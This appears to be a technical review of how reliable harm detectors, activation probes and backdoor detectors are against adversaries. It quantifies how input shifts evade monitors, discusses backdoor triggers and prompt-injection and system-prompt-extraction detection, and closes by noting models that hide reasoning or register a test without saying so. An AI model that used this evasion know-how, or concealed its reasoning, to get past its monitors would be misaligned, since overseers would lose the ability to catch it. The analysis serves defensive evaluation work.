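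Suppose a test set has four benign inputs with scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four harmful ones with scores 2.5, 3.5, 5 and 6. All eight scores are different, so without an adversary some rule classifies every input correctly. If each score can move by 0.5, the adversary can give the benign 2 the same score as the harmful 2.5, and the benign 3 the same score as the harmful 3.5. Every detector then misclassifies one input in each pair, so it makes at least two errors out of eight. The adversary can't match a third pair, and a detector that raises an alarm for scores above 4 makes exactly two errors.

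For whole distributions, this becomes a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another as cheaply as possible. Here a move of up to 2ε costs nothing and a longer one costs 1. Let D_ε be the lowest total cost, which is the share of benign inputs that can't get a harmful partner within reach. If the classes are equally common, the lowest possible error is

(1 − D_ε)/2

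When ε = 0, only identical inputs can be paired, so D_ε is the total variation distance and the formula gives the lowest error a detector can achieve without an adversary. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a shorter proof of nearly the same theorem. It also shows that detection becomes impossible, with an error of one half, exactly when the adversary can pair up the two distributions completely with no pair more than 2ε apart.

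For the two bell curves with means 0 and 3, the fraction of inputs that the adversary can pair is the area of overlap after shifting the harmful curve left by 2ε. With ε = 1, the curves are centred on 0 and 1 and overlap by 62%, so the minimum error is 31%. With ε = 1.5, the curves coincide and the minimum error is 50%.

*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes finding the best robust error by searching for the hardest pair of shifted distributions, which amounts to an optimal attack. This pair parallels Huber's least favourable pair. In this example, the attack with ε = 1 moves the means to 1 and 2, and the ordinary best test between the shifted distributions errs 31% of the time.

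Benign users rarely try to set off an alarm, so it is often more realistic to let only the harmful inputs move.

| Largest shift, in standard deviations | Minimum error, both classes move | Minimum error, only harmful inputs move | TPR at 1% FPR, only harmful inputs move | FPR needed to keep a 75% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 75% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 11% | 57% | 3% |
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 37% | 9% |
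| 1.5 | 50% | 23% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 31% | 9% | 37% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 1% | 75% |

The minimum error is the same whether each class moves by 1 or one class moves by 2. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (2018) proves a similar result for long sequences of observations, where only the sum of the two classes' budgets matters if the measure of change is a true distance.

The operator can't recover the lost detections by choosing another rule for the same score, because raising an alarm above 2.33 is still the most powerful test at a 1% FPR against the shifted harmful curve. The proof of optimality still holds, but the test's TPR is now 37%.

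These figures assume a limit on how far each input can be shifted. Applying the same limit to the average shift gives the adversary at least as much power, as Pydi and Jog show, because the adversary can leave some inputs alone and shift others further. About a quarter of harmful inputs are already below the threshold of 2.33 and need no shift, and many others are only just above it. An average shift of 0.82 standard deviations can put every harmful input under the threshold, whereas a cap of 1 on each input still leaves 37% above it.

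### When more observations stop helping

A monitor that combines many observations can normally make up for weak evidence by collecting more of it. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) shows when this fails. The attacker alters a long sequence from the harmful source, within a limit on the average change per observation, and the detector must keep its FPR low. The paper defines the security margin as the largest limit at which both error rates can still fall towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

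The margin is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change that turns one source into the other. The theorem applies when observations are independent and the detector uses only how often each value occurs.

Suppose a benign agent asks for confirmation before 70% of its actions and a harmful one before 50%. If an attacker makes the harmful agent ask before another 20% of its actions, the two rates become equal, and a monitor can't tell the agents apart by this statistic however long it watches. Random errors in 20% of the records would do much less damage, because they would remove as many confirmations as they added and leave the harmful agent's rate at 50%. Testing a monitor with random noise can therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

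The earlier monitor uses 100 observations, with a mean of 0 for a benign agent and 0.5 for a harmful one, and has a TPR of 99.6% at a 1% FPR. If the adversary lowers every observation from the harmful agent by 0.25, the TPR falls to 57%, and the operator needs 400 observations to get back to 99.6%. If the adversary can lower the harmful agent's observations by 0.5, no number of them is enough. Clipping doesn't help here because the shifted values all look ordinary.

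### The best rule changes too

In the example with two equally wide bell curves, the midpoint remains the best threshold for every shift below 1.5, but this is a lucky feature of the example. Beyond 1.5, the midpoint is worse than ignoring the input, and at a shift of 2 it errs 69% of the time.

Pydi and Jog also solve the case of normal distributions with different variances. In the earlier example with equal means and variances of 1 and 25, the best ordinary rule flags values more than 1.83 from zero and has an error of 18%. If an adversary can move inputs from both classes by 1, that rule's error rises to 42%, but a cut-off of 2.96 would limit it to 31%.

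Much more can go wrong when a detector combines several activations. Suppose it uses two uncorrelated activations with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. Their means are (1.5, 0.3) for harmful inputs and (−1.5, −0.3) for benign ones, and the adversary can move any input up to 0.5 in any direction.

| Linear rule | Weight on the second activation, relative to the first | Error without shifts | Error with shifts of 0.5 |
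|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant direction | 20 | 0.04% | 87% |
| First activation only | 0 | 6.7% | 16% |
| Difference-in-means | 0.2 | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| Best rule for shifts of 0.5 | 0.72 | 4.4% | 13.6% |

The discriminant direction is the most powerful detector on ordinary data, but under attack it does far worse than chance. It relies on the second activation because the class means there are six standard deviations apart. That gap is only 0.6 in absolute terms, so a shift of 0.5 moves a typical harmful input well into the benign range. A detector that ignores the second activation has an error rate over 150 times higher on ordinary data but is much harder to evade.

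Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, simplify a result of Bhagoji and colleagues into a formula for the last row. If the class means are μ and −μ and the shared covariance is Σ, the best weights are

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z)

The vector z is the allowed shift that minimizes the Mahalanobis distance of μ − z from zero. In the example, z is about (0.41, 0.29). The attack almost erases the difference in the second activation and uses the rest of its budget to reduce the difference in the first. The best rule uses the ordinary discriminant direction for the remaining difference, μ − z.

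With no shift, this formula gives the usual discriminant direction. When the adversary can move inputs equally far in every direction, the best direction turns towards the mean difference as the allowed shift approaches half the distance between the means. This is another reason why difference-in-means can be a sensible probe even when it looks clearly worse on a test set. Bhagoji and colleagues identify one special case in which the discriminant direction remains best for every size of allowed shift, where the adversary can move inputs further in directions in which the data naturally vary more.

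A developer can't tell from ordinary accuracy which situation they are in. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary. If their example has 900 activations, every activation in the first problem has variance 1 and class means of 0.2 and −0.2. In the second, one activation has means of 6 and −6, and the rest carry no information. The best detector for either problem makes about one error in a billion.

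If the adversary can change each activation by up to 0.2, it can erase every difference in the first problem, and no detector can beat guessing. In the second problem, the minimum error is still only about three in a billion. A probe that adds up weak evidence from hundreds of activations may be fragile in the same way as detectors in the first problem, although an adversary who controls only the input can't necessarily change every activation independently.

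A developer can learn the adversarially best rule from labelled data. Dan and colleagues do this by estimating μ and Σ and putting the estimates into the formula. The excess error shrinks in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of examples, as in ordinary linear discriminant analysis (LDA). But the developer has to specify the adversary's budget first, and setting it too high or too low reduces accuracy.

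### Is overlap really why classifiers fail?

The transport bound gives the minimum possible error, and trained classifiers can have much higher error. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the largest possible set of pairs. They then compared the resulting minimum error with the error of networks trained to resist attacks. The gap grew with the size of the allowed change and was especially large on CIFAR-10. There, training stopped working once the total change to an image could exceed a distance of 1.5, although it would take a much larger change to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

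Pydi and Jog likewise found a minimum error of zero for two CIFAR-10 classes when the adversary could change each pixel by up to 40 of its 255 brightness levels. So unavoidable overlap does not explain why real classifiers fail on these images when the changes are small, and the rules they learned are the more likely cause.

However, I would not read the zero as proof that a robust classifier for new photographs exists. A few thousand images are so spread out that hardly any are close together, and the calculation does not account for the photographs in between. Pydi and Jog make this point too, and try to fill the gaps by adding random noise around each image. When the noise is spread widely, the bound for CIFAR-10 at a total distance of 3 rises from zero to 25%, but the true figure depends on the distribution of photographs, which is unknown.

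### Rejecting altered inputs instead

Detecting altered inputs instead of classifying them correctly helps less than it seems to, as Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. In his setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It succeeds on an example if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance ε. Rejecting the original counts as a failure, since otherwise a detector could succeed by rejecting everything.

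From any such detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is equally reliable against changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input and use its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and use that label.

Suppose the detector succeeds on an original input, and an adversary moves that input by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 will find at least one input the detector accepts, because the original is within ε/2 of the moved input. Any other input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so if the detector accepts it, the label is correct. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

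In the bell-curve example, if both classes can move by 1, a rule that must always choose has an error of at least 31%. Rejecting scores between 1 and 2 cuts this to 16%, counting rejected originals as errors. No other band or rule can do better, by Tramèr's theorem, because 16% is also the minimum error of a rule that must always choose when the classes can move by 0.5.

The theorem has a large computational caveat, because the search in step 2 can be intractable for a neural network. A fast, robust detector would therefore not give anyone a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computing time into robustness. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and data seem to be the tighter constraint. On CIFAR-10, robust training can already reach 100% accuracy against attacks on the training images, but not against attacks on new ones.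 This argument rests on the state of the field in 2022 and could turn out to be wrong, but it shifts the burden of proof onto anyone who claims to have a very robust detector.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known, and none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough.

| Detector, tested on CIFAR-10 | Claimed accuracy when it can reject | Best known classifier at half the distance |
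|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | At least 75% | 30% |
| Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) | At least 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues (2019) | At least 66% | 79% |

The second row is the Mahalanobis score for image classifiers. Only the third row is plausible by this test.

One detector's claim fails even without the theorem. Its paper reported that the detector missed at most 5% of altered MNIST digits, at a false positive rate of up to 20%, when the changes were larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An adversary allowed changes that large can turn one digit into another. Tramèr thinks such results arise mainly because most of the papers tried a fixed set of attacks and treated success against those as success against all. Other researchers had already broken many of the 14 detectors with stronger attacks.

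Results that come with a proof are quite different. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of 4 brightness levels per pixel, and a certified detector had 37% against changes of 8. When the changes were twice as large, the guaranteed accuracy was 33% for the classifier and 32% for the detector. These results are close to what the theorem predicts.

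### What limits a real adversary?

Limiting the adversary to a fixed distance is convenient for proofs, but few real adversaries face that limit. They do have to keep the input harmful. Pydi and Jog distinguish two definitions of error that treat this requirement differently. The transport bound uses the first, in which an input keeps its original label wherever the adversary moves it. The second uses the correct label for the input after it has been moved, so an adversary who edits a harmful request until it is harmless has not evaded the detector. If every input has one true label, a detector that always assigns that label makes no errors under the second definition, so the error has no lower bound above zero.

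The transport bound is therefore too pessimistic if it counts such moves as evasions. It can also be too optimistic, since some very large changes leave the harm intact. Tramèr's proof has a related gap because it requires a true distance, and some natural measures of an attack's size, such as the area of a patch stuck onto an image, don't qualify.

It is more useful for a developer to ask which evidence the adversary can change while still causing the harm. Suppose the separation of 3 comes from two independent features, one with a separation of 2 that the adversary cannot change and one with a separation of 2.24 that they can change freely. If they make the second feature look like that of a benign input, the original detector's TPR at a 1% FPR falls from 75% to 16%. A detector that uses only the first feature has a TPR of 37% at the same FPR, with or without the attack. On an ordinary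 test set, which contains no such attacks, this detector looks worse than the original.

Limiting an adversary's access to a detector can also protect it. A shift of length 2 aimed directly at the d′ = 3 probe cuts its TPR to 9%. If the adversary doesn't know the probe's direction and picks a random direction in the space of 768 activations with equal spread, the same shift typically changes the score by 0.07 standard deviations, and the TPR stays near 75%.

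Keeping the benign data secret is a weaker defence. Barni and Tondi prove that the security margin stays the same when the attacker and the defender know the benign source only from samples, even if they have different samples, as long as the samples' length grows in proportion to that of the sequence under test. Attackers who supply training data have more access than assumed so far, and can design poison to avoid the latent separability that many filters rely on.

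Adversarial pressure has also degraded some language-model monitors. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) found that one probe's AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.43 in one of three adversarial settings.

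## How can reliance on unproved assumptions be tested and reduced?

A developer can check some of a detector's assumptions against new data. No data can settle assumptions about attacks that nobody has seen, but the developer can sometimes redesign the detector so that it no longer needs those assumptions.

### Comparing covariances and tails

The usual argument that a linear probe is optimal requires both classes to have the same covariance. A developer can check this on examples that played no part in training:

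1. Subtract each class's mean from its activations.
2. Compare the variances of the two classes along a fixed list of directions, such as the probe's own direction and the main axes of the benign data.
3. Shuffle the class labels many times and repeat step 2 each time, to see how large a difference chance alone produces.

The shuffling matters because estimated variances are noisy, so some difference will appear even if the true covariances are equal.

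A failed check doesn't always make the probe a bad choice. Suppose benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2. At a 1% FPR, the most powerful test flags scores above 2.33 and below −4.33, but flagging the low scores adds only about 0.01 percentage points to the TPR. A simple threshold is therefore almost optimal. However, the TPR is 63%, while a developer who assumed equal variances would have expected 75%.

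The classes may also differ along directions that the probe ignores. A developer can test whether this matters by training a flexible classifier on the same activations and checking whether its TPR at a 1% FPR is higher than the probe's.

Checking the tails only requires counting how many new benign inputs exceed the threshold. If a normal model is correct and is used to set the threshold for a 1% false positive rate (FPR), about 10 of 1,000 inputs should exceed it, and the count should fall between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time. The heavy-tailed data with 768 activations would give a count of about 250. For a 0.1% FPR threshold, an equally informative check needs at least ten times as many inputs.

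### How many examples does a claim need?

A TPR at a fixed low FPR is more useful to an operator than an AUROC, but it often depends on very few examples. The false-statement probe in *AgentDecept* caught 7 of 37 deceptive runs at a 1% FPR. The 95% confidence interval for that TPR runs from about 8% to 35%, and it doesn't include error in the threshold, which also comes from a finite sample. If the examples come in groups, such as turns of the same conversation, the interval should come from resampling whole groups.

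Tests of detectors that inspect whole models need to include clean models, which Pichler and colleagues found missing from most backdoor studies. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) included 20 clean classifiers for each of three image datasets. On pictures of house numbers, *Neural Cleanse* caught 80% to 100% of the backdoored classifiers, depending on the trigger, but it also flagged 8 of the 20 clean ones.

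Twenty clean models are still too few to confirm a low false positive rate, because even with no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean models with no false alarms, which is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models.

### Holding out whole families of harm

A random split puts examples of every known attack into both the training set and the test set, so it tests whether a detector recognises new examples of old attacks. It can hide poor performance on new types of attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports results for a classifier that detects prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to override an AI system's instructions. The classifier's accuracy was 100% on a random split, but fell to 75.5% when the researchers kept three types of attack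 out of the training data and used them for most of the test attacks.

Whole datasets can be held out for testing, just as attack types can. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers of malicious prompts on four language models and found that ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance on an unseen dataset by 8 to 16 percentage points. A likely reason is that prompts carry traces of their source. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with up to 96.6% accuracy, and if most prompts in a dataset have the same label, a detector can label most of them correctly by recognising the dataset rather than the attack.

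*Latent Undertow* (2026) held out each of 29 datasets in turn, training probes on the other 28 and testing them on the one held out. The best design had a mean AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 on new examples from familiar datasets. However, the probes failed completely on some datasets. On one, all five designs scored below 3%. The paper attributes this to a shift in the whole range of scores, which makes a threshold set on familiar data useless.

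At least one detector passes this test. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) held out each of four attack families in turn, and its detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average with no false alarms. All four families try to extract an AI system's hidden instructions, so they may resemble one another more than they resemble a new kind of attack. The benign test prompts also came from the same pool as the training prompts, so the test doesn't show how the detector handles unfamiliar benign users.

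The number of families limits what such a test can prove, however many examples each one contains. If a detector works on all four held-out families and the next family is a random draw from the same source, the 95% lower confidence bound on the chance that it works again is only 47%. With 29 successes out of 29, the bound would be 90%. Attackers don't choose families at random, so even these bounds are optimistic.

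Benign inputs also change, so they need the same treatment. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probe designs performed worse on prompts much longer than those in training.

### An AUROC of 0.998, with controls

A detector can also score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the harm. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) replayed 80 recorded web-browsing tasks to a model that reads screenshots and inserted a malicious instruction at one step of each. The instruction appeared as a banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's structure or as text returned by a tool. For each version, they trained a linear probe to tell the altered steps from clean ones. On 20 test tasks, the AUROC was 0.998 for the banner, 0.705 for the text in the page's structure and 0.771 for the tool text.

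The first control was a classifier whose only inputs were the step's position, the length of the task, the length of the prompt and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. It had an AUROC of 1.000 on both kinds of text injection, which was inevitable because inserting text always makes the prompt longer, while a clean prompt differs from itself by zero. A real monitor wouldn't have the clean version to compare with, but the result shows that a high AUROC on these test sets would not have been evidence that a probe was detecting malicious content.

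Li and colleagues changed only the banner's content, keeping its position, font and colour the same. They then ran the same probe without retraining it.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.49 (0.33 to 0.65) |
| Ordinary instruction | 0.993 | 0.72 (0.59 to 0.87) |
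| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.99 (0.97 to 1.00) |

The probe ranked gibberish as high as an attack, so most of the 0.998 comes from detecting a banner with text on it. The third row could reflect some sensitivity to meaning, but it is based on only five ordinary instructions. The interval in the second row is also wide enough to include a moderate difference. Li and colleagues added these controls after seeing the 0.998 and call them exploratory.

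With such results, a developer could probably claim that the probe distinguishes clean screens from this kind of banner on this dataset, but not that it detects malicious instructions. A probe trained only on the two kinds of text injection had an AUROC of 0.512 on the banners, close to chance, which supports this caution.

Programming errors can also inflate a detector's measured performance. During work on *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a bug replaced some of the text with placeholder strings, and the probe reached a perfect AUROC by detecting the placeholders. In another check, the same safety classifier supplied both the labels and the baseline predictions, so the baseline's AUROC was 1.00 by construction. Tramèr's reduction provides another way to check robustness claims, because a claim is probably wrong if it implies a classifier more robust than any known.

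### Does the detector add anything?

A probe on a model's activations is supposed to detect harm that the model's own behaviour would miss. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested this on 15 language models, using harmful and benign requests reworded or wrapped in persuasive framing. The paper treated each model's refusals as a detector and set each monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused.

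Monitors that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while refusals caught 32%. But part of that gain came from refusals in unusual words that the researchers' list of refusal phrases had missed. These monitors also largely followed the model's decision to refuse, so they can't be relied on when a model is fully willing to help.

To separate the harm in a prompt from a model's decision to refuse it, Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. If both models' monitors measured only harm, they would rank these prompts identically. Every prompt that model A refused is one that model B answered, so a ranking that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.6 would predict B's with an AUROC of 0.4. The two AUROCs would always add up to 1, so a sum above 1 shows that the monitors follow their own models' decisions.

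Activations at the end of the user's request passed this test but detected less. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs ranked harm better than the original version of one such monitor on all 15 models. Such a classifier takes almost no compute, so there is little reason to omit it from a comparison. However, at the same FPR on benign prompts, the probes in *When Benchmarks Lie* outperformed three language-model classifiers on attacks hidden in documents or aimed at agents.

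### Noise that the defender adds

The theorem of Xian and colleagues assumes that clean inputs are normally distributed, which nobody can guarantee. The detector in *CBD* decides whether an image classifier contains a backdoor, and the normal distribution in its detection proof is one that the defender creates:

1. Take one clean image from each class and make 1,024 copies, adding random normal noise with standard deviation σ to each.
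2. Record what share of each image's copies the classifier gives each label.
3. Average these shares over all the images. The largest average is the score.

A clean classifier mostly gives the noisy copies their correct label, so with ten classes each label's average is near 10%. If a backdoor's trigger changes images only slightly and still works on noisy images, every triggered image must lie inside a large region that the classifier gives the attacker's target label. Each clean image is close to its triggered version, so noise often pushes it into that region, which raises the target label's average.

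The Neyman-Pearson lemma puts a number on this. Noisy copies of a clean image and of its triggered version follow two normal distributions with the same known spread, whose centres are a distance Δ apart. If a share π of the triggered copies get the target label, the share of clean copies that get it is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Δ/σ)

The Neyman–Pearson lemma applies because the region that has probability π under one distribution and the lowest possible probability under the other is the most powerful test between them. If the bound exceeds the detector's threshold for every image, the detector is certain to raise an alarm.

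If σ = 1.15, the value the researchers used for traffic signs, and a trigger works on 90% of noisy copies, the bound is 74% for a change of Δ = 0.75 and 24% for a change of 2.3. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of 0.75 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image alters each value by only about 3.5 of its 255 levels.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold. The defender trains up to 100 "shadow" models, with the same architecture as the suspect model, on a small set of clean data and computes the same score for each. The guarantee on false alarms assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which was true on all four datasets in the paper. With a 5% target and 100 shadow models, the guarantee limits the expected false positive rate to about 6%. But the best results came from discarding the 20% of shadow models with the highest scores, which raises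 that limit to about 25%.

| Dataset | Backdoored models caught | Detection guaranteed | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These results use the best noise levels and cover 50 attacks per dataset, all with random patterns and Δ of at most 0.75. On traffic signs with a visible square patch as the trigger, the detector caught 90% of the backdoored models, but the theorem guaranteed detection of only 15%, because the patch changes the image much more than the random patterns do.

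The design therefore replaces an assumption about clean data with assumptions about the trigger. The trigger must be small and survive noise, and there must be only one trigger and one target label. A defender can't check these conditions on a suspect model, since computing Δ and π requires the trigger. But the conditions do describe precisely which attacks the detector cannot miss.

WaNet, the attack that warps the whole image, falls outside that description because its trigger doesn't survive noise. For the same reason, a defender can disable it by classifying many noisy copies of each input and taking a majority vote. Xiang and colleagues hope the two kinds of guarantee could together cover every attack, one for strong triggers and the other for weak ones, but a large sticker that survives noise would currently escape both.

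### Pooling evidence over many inputs

An operator can also depend less on having a good score by combining many weak ones. Suppose a probe's scores for harmful and benign inputs differ by only half a standard deviation (d′ = 0.5). At a 1% FPR, it catches 3.4% of harmful inputs, too few to be useful on single inputs. Averaging n independent scores divides their standard deviation by √n, so the separation grows to 0.5√n. For batches of 36 inputs, the separation is 3, and the operator can catch 75% of all-harmful batches while flagging 1% of all-benign ones.

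Real batches contain mostly benign traffic, which weakens the evidence. If a share f of the batch is harmful, the average moves by only 0.5f, so the number of inputs needed grows in proportion to 1/f².

| Harmful share of the batch | Inputs needed for a separation of 3 | Harmful inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 36 |
| 20% | 900 | 180 |
| 5% | 14,400 | 720 |
| 1% | 360,000 | 3,600 |

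A better test statistic doesn't help much. At 5%, even the most powerful test, which requires knowing both distributions and the harmful share, would need roughly 12,700 inputs.

Collecting 14,400 inputs delays detection. A service that receives a million inputs a day collects that many in about 21 minutes, but an operator monitoring a single account that sends 100 prompts a day needs 144 days, and by then the account has sent 720 harmful prompts. An attacker can also spread harmful prompts across accounts or add harmless prompts to each one.

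Pooling also adds the assumption that inputs are independent. But benign traffic shifts together when there is a big news story or a new group of users. Suppose such shared causes give any two scores a correlation of 0.001, which is too small to notice. The standard deviation of the average of 14,400 scores is then almost four times what the calculation assumed, and the FPR is 28% instead of 1%. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because the separation can never exceed 0.8. The operator has to measure how much batch averages vary from day to day instead of calculating it from single inputs.

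*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, applies pooling to language models. A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. This one compares the batch under inspection with a reference set of activations without attacks, so it needs no examples of harm. It also identifies which features of the activations differ. On a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safety training), it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

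The operator must still make sure that the reference contains no attacks and that benign traffic hasn't changed since it was collected. Otherwise an alarm may only mean that the users are different.

### Monitors that read internal activity

A developer may need a monitor before anyone can prove much about its error rates. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team is now focusing on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words. Lindsey argues that improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that read internal activations has become more urgent, because monitors that read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security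 Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2 December 2026) that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into text. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their main findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.
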